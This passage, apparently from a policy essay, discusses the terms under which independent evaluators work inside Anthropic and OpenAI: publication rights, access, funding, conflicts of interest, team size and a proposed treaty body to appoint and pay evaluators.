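| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it but can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

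METR's terms at Anthropic would suit the sabotage example best. METR's researchers could talk to the engineers who noticed the problem and then publish their own assessment. Under Apollo Research's terms, an evaluator who learned of the problem from an OpenAI employee could not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or she established it independently. She could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

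The employee might also find it hard to approach her privately. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if staff OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo Research's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

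The most serious objection to this arrangement is that evaluators depend on companies for access, and one who publishes a damaging report may not get invited back. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It still published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May and received wider access that October. This shows that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access, but not that every evaluator would take the risk.

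The terms have depended on bargaining. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. A treaty could set the same terms for every laboratory in advance.

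Some evaluators have commercial ties as well. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and which was already its partner in a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A treaty body would need to know about such talks as well as signed contracts.

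The companies also worry about their secrets. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks to rivals less likely, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on a single company and keep them from noticing when two laboratories had measured the same thing differently. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

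Small teams can also miss a great deal. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would struggle just to keep up with its internal documents. His company may benefit from demand for more audits, but a recent case supports him. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three researchers investigated OpenAI's part in the July attack on Hugging Face, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

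A treaty body could choose the evaluators itself, rotate them between laboratories and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that no company could reward or punish them. Placing ten people in each of five laboratories, at a full annual cost of $500,000 per person, would cost $25 million a year. That is two and a half times the American institute's 2024 budget, but an eighth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in AI safety under its plans with Accenture, which Tom's Guide puts at $1 billion or more over five years. The companies could afford the evaluators, but their governments would first have to agree to let people who answer to an international body work inside the laboratories.
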